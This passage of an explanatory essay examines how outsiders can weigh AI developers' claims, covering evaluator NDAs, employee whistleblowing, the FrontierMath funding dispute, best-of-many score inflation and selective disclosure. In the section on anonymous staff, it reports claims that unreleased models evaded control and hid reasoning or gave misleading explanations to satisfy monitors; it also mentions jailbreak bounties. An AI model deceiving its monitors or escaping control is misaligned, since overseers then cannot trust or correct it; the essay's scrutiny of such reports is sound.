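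The evaluator could still repeat the test on the public model after launch. If the fault still occurred in 15% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in 40 new runs would be more than 99% (1 − 0.85^40), and the evaluator could publish the new results under the exception for released models. If the fault never appeared, the evaluator would know that something had changed, but not whether OpenAI had repaired the model or added a filter that hides the fault. The evaluator also could not publish the earlier result for comparison.

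After two years, the evaluator could publish the original finding if it contained no trade secret. Publication would help historians and anyone checking whether OpenAI's statements at the time were accurate. It would hardly help customers, because OpenAI would probably have replaced the model by then. Two years before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, OpenAI had not yet released the full version of o1, which it has since replaced several times.

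A court could order the result disclosed earlier, but somebody with the power to demand it would first have to suspect that it existed. The exception covers only disclosures that the law requires, so it doesn't cover a voluntary call to a regulator or a journalist. Even under a court order, the evaluator would have to ask the judge to keep the material confidential.

### Correcting errors and refusing permission

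OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. Both aims are reasonable, because an evaluator can misread a result, run the wrong version of a model, or publish a detail that helps an attacker.

A developer doesn't need a veto to correct factual errors and protect hazardous or proprietary details. A contract could give it, say, two weeks to point out errors and mark such details. The evaluator would correct the errors it accepted, remove the marked details and publish its conclusion, along with any objections the developer still had. OpenAI's wording also allows the company to refuse approval because the conclusion is embarrassing, since nothing in the excerpts limits its approval to the two purposes it gives. It may never have refused for that reason.

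Medical schools have faced the same problem with drug companies that pay for clinical trials. In a survey published in 2005 by Michelle Mello and colleagues, more than 85% of administrators at American medical schools said their office would not approve a contract term that let the sponsor decide whether results should be published. Evaluators of AI models have less bargaining power than medical schools because only the developer can supply an unreleased model.

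Several evaluators have published after OpenAI's review, including METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular. METR wrote that it had made no changes to "conclusions, takeaways or tone" as a result, a statement OpenAI quoted in its survey answers. The statement is good evidence about that report but much weaker evidence about OpenAI's general practice, since any report that OpenAI refused would be missing from the published ones. How much a veto should lower a reader's confidence depends on how often developers use it, which outsiders don't know.

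OpenAI says it offers to pay all its evaluators, that some decline, and that "No payment is ever contingent on the results". If so, an evaluator does not lose its fee by reporting bad results. It might still worry about losing access to future unreleased models, which it needs to do its work, because OpenAI does not promise in the post to keep working with evaluators whose findings it dislikes. That worry applies even to METR and the government institutes, which OpenAI says have no financial ties to it.

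### What other developers disclosed

The Future of Life Institute asked developers which publication arrangements applied to their outside evaluators. Companies could choose more than one, because different evaluators may have different terms. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the survey. The table shows what the institute recorded for the other five.

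| Developer | Evaluators' own reports on tests before release | The developer's account of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Allowed after review and approval; some findings stay internal | OpenAI has the final say |
| Anthropic | Allowed after review and possible redaction | Anthropic wrote its own summary |
| Google DeepMind | No arrangement selected | Google DeepMind has the final say |
| Meta | Not specified | Meta summarised Apollo Research's findings |
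| Z.ai | Commissioned no outside tests | None |

OpenAI gave by far the longest answer, which is partly why outsiders know more about its restrictions. Google DeepMind looks more restrictive. It selected only the option saying that it had published its own summary of the evaluators' findings. Anthropic didn't say who decides if the company wants to remove something and the evaluator objects. That is the most important question, because a "possible redaction" could be anything from a password to the main conclusion.

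The questionnaire also offered a stronger arrangement, in which the developer commits in advance to reproduce an independently written report in full. None of the five is recorded as choosing it. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, chose it in an earlier round in 2025. But Zhipu also said that it "intend[ed]" to share its model with evaluators and preferred not to name them. A promise to reproduce reports in full means little if nobody can identify who wrote them, and by 2026 the company was reporting no outside tests.

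Similar terms apply to some bug bounties, in which developers pay outsiders who find ways past a model's safeguards. In spring 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a method that would get GPT-5.5 to answer all five of OpenAI's biology questions. The NDA covered every prompt, answer and finding. Anthropic pays up to $35,000, and participants may reveal that its programme exists and that they belong to it. Google lets researchers decide when to disclose, though it expects advance notice and can withhold the reward if they put users in immediate danger. Developers have good reasons to keep a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret, but an NDA that covers all findings can also hide how many people succeeded, even though that number would not help an attacker.

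### METR's rules for its own staff

Evaluators add restrictions of their own. METR has described the policy it had in place in February 2026, which sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR assigns the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it refers to. Only the researchers on that evaluation can see what the model writes. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

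The policy warns staff not to confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because people could then work out which models it can access. It also lists betting on public prediction markets as an easy mistake to make, since staff may have inside knowledge. Staff must base anything they say about a developer only on public information. They may compare two models' published results, but outside official communications they should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company has anything close to a given ability.

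These rules make it safer for developers to share models with METR, which might get less access without them. They also limit what outsiders can learn from METR's staff. A researcher who seems relaxed in an interview may be keeping quiet about something alarming, as the policy requires. METR's official reports are therefore a better source of evidence about unreleased models than casual remarks by its staff, which are best read as comments on public facts.

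### What employees may say

Employees usually know more than an evaluator with three weeks' access, and for a time OpenAI placed stricter limits on what they could say. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and could not reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused to sign even though he expected to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

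Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents containing the provision, some with Altman's signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from the promise unless it was mutual. Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that the company was removing those terms and would not enforce existing ones against people who raised safety concerns.

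A promise not to criticise a company is broader than an NDA, because it can rule out even criticism based on public facts. Until May 2024, outsiders did not know that they could conclude nothing from the fact that a former OpenAI employee had not complained.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI. They alleged that the company's agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower awards and get its consent before giving information to federal authorities. SEC rules forbid companies, including private ones, from obstructing people who want to report possible breaches of securities law. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for making departing staff give up their right to such awards. OpenAI said that its policy protected employees' right to make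 protected disclosures. The SEC does not normally reveal whether it is investigating a complaint.

Securities law is poorly suited to this problem because a company can train a dangerous model without deceiving any investor. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a broader point in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

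California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills the gap. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no other law. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. It also exempts their reports from the state's public records law, so the public may still not learn of the danger.

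OpenAI's current terms make roughly the same distinction. The institute's survey asked whether companies protect staff who go to regulators, journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the most generous answer, but added that its policy specifically protects disclosures to agencies that enforce the law. Elsewhere in the survey, it conceded that its confidentiality clauses could affect "some forms of public disclosure". It also said it has no non-disparagement clauses except where an individual has signed a mutual one.

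The survey listed five kinds of concern that a whistleblowing policy might explicitly cover. OpenAI selected four, leaving out misleading communications about AI capabilities, including gaps between what a company says in public and what it does in private. OpenAI's policy may still protect a report of misleading communications on other grounds, for example if the statement also broke the law. But an employee who reported that a system card made a model look safer than internal tests showed would be less certain of protection than one who reported a breach of the company's safety framework.

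A good written policy may also have little effect if the company treats its critics harshly. The institute gave Meta's policy a reasonably good score but said the company undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

### What anonymous staff can add

Staff who want the public to know about an unreleased model have good reason to speak anonymously. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more capable than those on sale, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, keeping the models under control had been difficult or at times impossible in some tests, and some models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy the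 people monitoring them.

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some of the sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. This disagreement makes a coordinated publicity campaign less likely, since a company wanting free advertising would be unlikely to ask its staff to call for an end to its business. Employees who hold shares could also have lost money because of the story.

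Outsiders learned from the article that people close to the work were debating whether to keep the next models for internal use only, and that some feared executives would put profit before safety. They could not have got this information from a system card. The article has so many sources that one disgruntled person is unlikely to have invented the debate. Parts of the account fit the public record, including OpenAI's September pause, which lasted until 1 October according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). According to Business Today, Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, to strengthen security around a recent model.

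The article cannot show how widely staff share these fears. Axios described its sources as familiar with internal discussions, and a longer version of the text in Інше ТВ's *Біда. Розробники ШІ вже не знають, як його контролювати* (2026) places them both inside and outside the two companies, so the number of employees among them is unknown. If there were 20, and the companies employed 10,000 people between them (a round figure for illustration), they would be 0.2% of the staff. Worried people are also more likely than others to talk to a reporter.

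The number of sources also doesn't establish what happened in a test. If 20 people heard about one alarming test at the same meeting, they count as one source for what the model did. To assess the claim that control was "at times impossible", a reader would need to know which model was tested, what the testers had told it to do, which controls they had in place, how many runs they did, and how many went wrong. None of the published accounts of the article includes these details. The sources may not have known them, or may have withheld them to avoid being identified.

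Outsiders can check claims about capability more easily than claims about control. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used a research version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The communities behind Lean, software that checks proofs step by step, say they have verified it, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Anyone with the proof file can repeat that check without access to the model. Outsiders have no equivalent file for checking a claim that a model deceived its monitors, and a correct proof doesn't show whether the model that helped write it follows its instructions.

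Neither company confirmed the most serious claims. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Exame points out that neither announced a general halt to releases. OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra a week earlier doesn't contradict the sources, who were talking about later models.

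Employees have also spoken under their own names, usually in more general terms. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Readers can look up the signatories, who include Dario Amodei. But the letter does not call for a slowdown now, and someone could sign it without having seen a frightening test result.

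When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Both men risked their reputations by saying this under their own names, so their statements are better evidence of what Anthropic's researchers believe than an unnamed source's would be. The statements contain no test results, so a reader who wants to know whether a particular model is dangerous still depends on what the developer agrees to release.

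## FrontierMath: a benchmark paid for by a company it tested

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, announced a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath. More than 60 mathematicians had written the problems, and Epoch kept almost all of them unpublished to keep them out of models' training data. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, but each has a definite answer, often a whole number, that a program can check. No model at the time solved more than 2% of the problems. Epoch did not mention in its announcement that OpenAI had paid for the work.

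Epoch AI set out the terms two months later in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing. OpenAI would receive the statements of those 50 but not the solutions, so that Epoch could test models on problems whose solutions no developer had. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score without asking OpenAI. It needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, and permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement.

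Epoch asked for that permission before the November announcement and got it shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI unveiled its model o3. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark", as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports. The line did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had most of the answers. Epoch explained this only in January, after a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong.

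### What the mathematicians knew

Epoch had asked its contributors to keep the problems secret and not even discuss them by email. Many took this to mean that no AI company would see their work. Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, said that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly told her they hadn't known OpenAI would have exclusive access, and that most of them weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known (TechCrunch, *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI*, 2025). Six people out of more than 60 are too few to show how common that feeling was, but Epoch accepts that many contributors didn't know about the arrangement.

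Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI stopped it from naming the company, but by its own account it could still tell contributors that the sponsor was an AI company. It told only some of them. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, called this a mistake and said Epoch should also have pushed harder for the right to be open about the partnership from the start. The sponsor's identity mattered to contributors because some people charge a company more than a non-profit, or refuse to work for the company at all.

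### The 25% score

OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems. The company had run the test itself, using its own copy of the problems. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said during the launch that the result came from "aggressive" settings for test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer.

The obvious worry was that o3 had been trained on the answers. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but the agreement was verbal, so outsiders could not read it and Epoch would have had trouble enforcing it. OpenAI could also have kept the agreement and still gained an advantage, because a developer can test many experimental versions of a model on a set of problems and keep whichever does best, without training on any of them. The LessWrong post *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* therefore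 asked for confirmation that OpenAI had used the problems for one evaluation run and nothing else. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said on social media that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, told Fortune that the presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). He wanted OpenAI to disclose its business arrangements with Epoch and whether it had trained directly or indirectly on the material. The demand was reasonable, though he had no evidence that the score was false.

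Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that the score was genuine, that OpenAI hadn't trained on the problems, and that it had no incentive to lie about its internal results. But he said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out set.

The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, disagreed about both the incentive and the held-out set. He argued that a company fighting to dominate a market can profit from a lie even if the lie lasts only until its rivals have fallen too far behind. This argument is about technology companies in general and doesn't establish whether OpenAI lied about o3. His objection to the held-out set is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. OpenAI would have the questions and could find mathematicians to solve them, just as Epoch could, so hiding the answers would protect the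 test only if OpenAI didn't go to that trouble.

Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Glazer independently assess o3. Epoch did test the model three months later, though largely on problems OpenAI already had.

### About 10% for the released model

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch published its own results on 18 April (Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*). The released model solved about 10% of the problems.

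Epoch had not been involved in OpenAI's runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more computing power, or that the problems differed. OpenAI had used the 180 problems in the November 2024 version, while Epoch used 290 from a February 2025 version. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that had tested an earlier o3 on its own puzzles, said that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested (quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*).

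The change of problems cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is about 29 correct answers. Assuming the larger set contained nearly all of the smaller one, the released o3 would have scored only 16% on OpenAI's 180 problems even if all 29 correct answers had been among them. Luck is also unlikely to explain the gap, because the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. They run from about 19% to 32% for OpenAI's score and from about 7% to 14% for Epoch's.

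There is better evidence that OpenAI used a different model and more computing power. The ARC Prize Foundation had used both versions and had no stake in the FrontierMath score. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure for o3, which BusinessGhana describes as matching Epoch's. If that figure came from a run with less computing power, as Chen's remark suggests, OpenAI had already measured most of the gap before anyone else tested the model. OpenAI's 25% was probably accurate for a system that customers could not buy. A better harness may also have contributed, but nobody outside OpenAI has shown that it did.

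The lower score is also some evidence that OpenAI kept its promise. OpenAI had the solutions to at least 240 of the 290 problems in Epoch's test. A model that had learned those solutions should have scored far above 10%, so the released o3 probably hadn't learned them. The score is weaker evidence about the December version, which was a different model.

### Funding, access and accuracy

In January 2025 Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish this information without being asked. Its FrontierMath pages now carry a notice that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, which announces a newer benchmark of unsolved problems, names that benchmark's funder, Schmidt Sciences, in the first line. Epoch charges for the programs that check proposed solutions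 but has committed to offer them to everyone on the same terms. Nobody had solved the problems when Epoch published them, so no sponsor could have had the answers in advance.

A company can pay for a test of its own model without distorting the result. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, paid Epoch to test its model Grok 4. Epoch signed no NDA and kept the right to publish whatever it found, which matters more in this case than who paid. It reported that Grok 4 had scored 2% on Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems that OpenAI had commissioned as an extension of FrontierMath. Although network faults lost some of the model's answers, such a low score suggests that xAI's payment did not buy a flattering result.

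Access is a separate matter from funding, because a developer could have the answers to a benchmark it didn't pay for. Epoch protected Tier 4 better than the original set. Of the 48 problems it kept private, it gave OpenAI 28 with their solutions and withheld both the questions and solutions for the other 20, which largely meets Romer's objection. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once in two runs, five from the 20 withheld and three from the 28 shared. If access had helped much, one would expect more of the solved problems to come from the shared set, but eight problems are too few to rule out a small advantage.

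Testing can weaken this protection. Epoch ran one of those two tests by typing the problems into OpenAI's web app, so the held-out questions passed through OpenAI's computers. When Epoch tested a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download, it kept the questions off DeepSeek's computers by using another company's servers.

In May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). These errors are the benchmark's largest known fault, and they had nothing to do with OpenAI's money or access. Epoch released a corrected set on 12 June, having repaired 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original 350 (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*).

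Such errors can lower the scores of good models. Epoch had misstated one of the public sample problems, and several models lost the mark for correctly answering the question as written. Scores rose after the June correction but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Comparisons between models were therefore more reliable than any single percentage. Even without errors, percentages on a secret test are hard to interpret. The LessWrong post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that people who can't see the problems can't tell whether a higher score means that a model reasons better or that more of the problems were easier than their writers had thought.

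The errors offer one way to look for cheating. A model that has memorised the answer key may repeat its wrong answers, which good reasoning should not produce. Epoch has the old answers and could check how often each company's models gave them.

An earlier correction shows why readers need to know about a benchmark's funding even when the funding has changed nothing. In January 2026 Epoch fixed two faulty Tier 4 problems, and only OpenAI's models gained. Epoch logged both changes, with reasons, and re-ran the second problem on every model that had scored over 10%. Nothing in the log suggests favouritism. But the problems are secret, so outsiders can't check the corrections themselves and need to know who paid for the benchmark to decide how far to trust them.

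### GPT-6 Astra's 97.6%

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists each model's best score at any effort setting. It includes a general note that tests of GPT models took place in OpenAI's "research environment or via our API", the service through which outside software uses a model. The note suggests that OpenAI ran the test, as it had with o3, but doesn't specify who marked the answers.

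The 97.6% score is a hint that Epoch was involved. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, and a model that solves 40 of the 41 private ones scores 97.6%. If Epoch was still withholding its 20 problems, OpenAI could not have tested Astra on the full private set without Epoch's help. In that case, Epoch must have either run the model through the API or handed over the questions and marked the answers.

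On the same assumption, Astra can't owe its score mainly to OpenAI's access. Epoch removed seven Tier 4 problems in June, so at least 13 of the 20 withheld problems would have remained, and a model that missed only one problem overall must have solved at least 12 of them. Rival models' scores support the same conclusion. In OpenAI's table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%, or 36 of 41 problems, although Epoch's agreement gave Anthropic no access to the answers. Epoch AI's *AI in math* also reports that Astra ranked first in September on Epoch's own index of mathematical ability, though an index built from benchmark scores does not show who ran each test.

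The exact figure is less certain than the general conclusion, because a single answer changes a score by 2.4 points. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed several numbers in the announcement around the time of publication, and changed an older model's score on one test from 83% to 80.5% and back. OpenAI said that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal. That may well be true, but readers could judge such changes better if OpenAI stated beside each score who ran the test and who marked it.

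## Which results and test conditions get reported

A developer can mislead readers with accurate scores. It may run a test many times and publish only the best result, or leave out a test that went badly. It may also give a model more help in the tests it uses for marketing than in the tests it uses to assess the model's dangers. Outsiders rarely see these choices, but they can estimate how large some of the effects are.

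### The best of many scores

Every test score is partly luck. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score. Let μ be their shared true score and σ the standard deviation of the luck, which measures how far a score typically falls from μ. If the luck follows a bell curve (a normal distribution), one version scores below μ + zσ with probability Φ(z), the share of the curve to the left of z. All 27 score below it with probability Φ(z)^27. This equals one half when Φ(z) = 0.5^(1/27) ≈ 0.975, or z ≈ 1.95. So half the time, the published score is more than 1.95 standard deviations above the true score.

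The average gain is slightly larger, at 2.00 standard deviations. For N versions it is the integral of z · N · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(N−1) over all z, where φ(z) is the height of the curve.

| Equally good versions tested | Average inflation of the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Reporting the best of five tries inflates a score more than half as much as reporting the best of 27. On a test of 100 questions, the score of a model that would get 83% right in the long run has a σ of about 3.8 points, so the best of 27 such models would score 90 or 91. The real gain would probably be smaller, because versions of one model tend to miss the same questions, whereas the formula is for scores that vary independently.

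A developer can also inflate a single model's score by varying the prompt, the settings or the number of runs and reporting the best result. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra gave each model's best score at any effort setting, which can slightly inflate the scores of every model in the table. A developer that wanted a model to look harmless could instead publish the lowest of several scores on a test of dangerous abilities.

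### Meta's private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, uses the votes to score and rank the models. Developers can also test unreleased models there anonymously. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled contests on the site between January and March 2025. They found 10 private models from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. Meta's total was 43 when they included the site's separate ranking for image tasks.

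Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they don't know whether or how much Meta gained by choosing among them. Instead, they ran an experiment in which they entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, a gap wide enough to fit four models from other companies or laboratories. The researchers then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

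LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is only noise. That is correct, but a developer that publishes the best of many scores benefits from this noise.

LMArena and Singh and colleagues disagree less about the size of the effect than their language suggests. LMArena estimates that a developer gains about 11 points by testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. By the table above, the best of 50 should gain 2.25 standard deviations, so LMArena's estimate implies a σ of about 5 points. The margins of error in the experiment with identical copies were roughly 21 points either way, which implies a σ of about 11. For 27 equally good variants, the inflation would be about 10 points on LMArena's figures and about 21 on those of Singh and colleagues. A model with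 an 11-point lead wins about 51.6% of contests against the lower-rated model. Few users would notice that difference, but it can move a model up several places in a crowded ranking.

Singh and colleagues also simulated much larger gains. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The same simulation can't produce both figures, because adding variants raises the expected maximum score. LMArena points out that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. The simulated variants also differ in real quality, so part of the gain comes from finding a better model, which LMArena considers a service that a good benchmark should provide.

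That defence works only if the developer releases the model that won. In April 2025 LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model on its ranking was an experimental version customised to please human voters (quoted by Willison [2025], a programmer who writes about AI). LMArena then added the version that people could download, but until then people could learn little about it from the ranking.

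Private testing also gives developers the visitors' requests, which they can train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from none to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of test questions resembling the site's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and that an AI model judges the answers, so the experiment can't show how much a developer would gain on the live site. It is still good evidence that training on such data can raise a score on similar questions without making a model much better in general.

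Most of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site, and they disclose this. LMArena denies favouring large companies and says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This weakens the complaint that only a few favoured companies had access, but reporting only the best of several scores still biases the result upward.

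The site has since tightened some of its rules. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score on launch day to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it has tested it again. Scores based on votes from before release remain preliminary until enough visitors have voted afterwards. The new votes reduce any inflation caused by luck in the old ones. If Arena pooled 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, an inflation of 11 points would shrink to about 6.6, and it would keep shrinking as more people voted.

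Developers may still test several variants, and Arena reports the private results only to them. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every result and to set a fixed limit, such as three variants at a time. A reader who sees a new model at the top of the ranking can't correct its score for selection without knowing how many variants were tested. Waiting a few weeks for fresh votes is the better remedy.

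### What silence reveals

Economists have argued that a seller can't hide bad news by keeping quiet. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), Grossman imagined a seller whose box could hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing about the number but may not lie about it. A buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said that it held at least three. Paul Milgrom published a similar argument the same year, and *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises it.

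The same argument applies to test scores. Suppose developers' scores on a safety test are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and higher scores are better. If only developers scoring above 90 publish, the silent ones average 45, so any developer with a score between 45 and 90 would look better by publishing. Once they do, the remaining silent developers average 22.5, and those above that figure publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until no developer with a score above zero has a reason to stay silent.

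Grossman's buyers know that the seller knows how many apples are in the box, but outsiders often don't know whether a developer has run a test at all. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asks why managers withhold news, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without helping competitors. One answer is that investors can't tell a manager with bad news from one with no news. Kevin Smith of Stanford University sets out the mathematics in a lecture, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

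Let q be the probability, in readers' eyes, that the developer ran the test. A developer that did run it publishes any score above some threshold T and withholds the rest. One that did not run it has no way to prove this. Readers who see no result must average over the two possibilities. If there was no test, their best guess at the score is 50. If the developer is hiding a result, which has probability q × T/100, the hidden score averages T/2. At the threshold, publishing and silence make the developer look equally good, so T must equal the readers' estimate:

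T = [(1 − q) × 50 + q × (T/100) × (T/2)] / [(1 − q) + q × (T/100)]

The solution is T = 100 × √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)). If readers think there is a 50% chance that the developer ran the test, q is 0.5 and the developer withholds scores below about 41. If they are 90% sure that it ran the test, it withholds only scores below about 24. A developer with a score of 35 would withhold it in the first case and publish it in the second.

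Silence also becomes more informative as q rises. When q is 0.5, the developer is withholding a bad result in about 29% of cases of silence, and when q is 0.9, in about 68%. If readers were certain that the test was run, T would fall to zero and the original argument would hold.

A developer could provide that certainty by publishing a list of every test it ran on a model, including those whose results it withholds. The names and purposes of the tests would seldom help an attacker. Readers could then ask about each missing result, and a developer with a mediocre score would have a reason to publish it so that nobody assumed the worst. But the list would need to be complete, and a developer could leave off its most embarrassing test unless it had registered its tests in advance or an outsider could check its records.

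Even a complete list of tests would not make developers publish every result. Smith's lecture also covers the case in which publishing harms the developer, for example because competitors learn from it. If scores are evenly spread and the harm is equivalent to losing c points, the threshold for publishing, T, solves T − c = T/2, so T = 2c. If the harm is equivalent to losing 10 points, developers withhold scores below 20 even though everyone knows they ran the test.

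It also isn't always obvious which result counts as good news. A high score for finding software flaws may please security customers and alarm regulators. Silence may then be the safest choice, as the title of the CLS Blue Sky Blog article suggests. And Grossman assumed that anyone could check a seller's statement after the sale, for example by weighing a diamond, but outsiders can't check a score from a private test.

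### Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Two launches in 2025 came without a system card. One was Grok 4, which xAI released in July, saying only that it had evaluated the model internally (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

Outsiders then argued about whether the tests existed. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified* (Al-Sibai) reports that Boaz Barak of OpenAI complained that there was no information about any evaluation of dangerous capabilities, and that Samuel Marks of Anthropic said xAI did nothing to assess safety before release. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company had run no such evaluations. Barak and Marks work for xAI's competitors, and Hendrycks advised xAI. Without a document, none of them could settle the question.

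Marks and Hendrycks disagreed about q. Readers could infer nothing from xAI's silence if they believed Marks, because they thought there were no test results. If they believed Hendrycks, they had more reason to suspect that the results were bad. A developer that is vague about whether it tests its models can therefore hide more than one known to test them thoroughly, though its vagueness also gives customers a reason to doubt its competence.

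xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, more than a month after the launch. In it the company claimed record results on difficult academic and industry benchmarks, and described the risks of malicious use and loss of control that its evaluations and safeguards addressed. Customers had been using the model for weeks by then.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, claiming that it beat competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins", but published no model card with it, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). A six-page card followed about three weeks later. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* reports that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called its information on safety tests "meager". Google said it had not broken its commitments and promised a fuller technical report when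 the final version came out.

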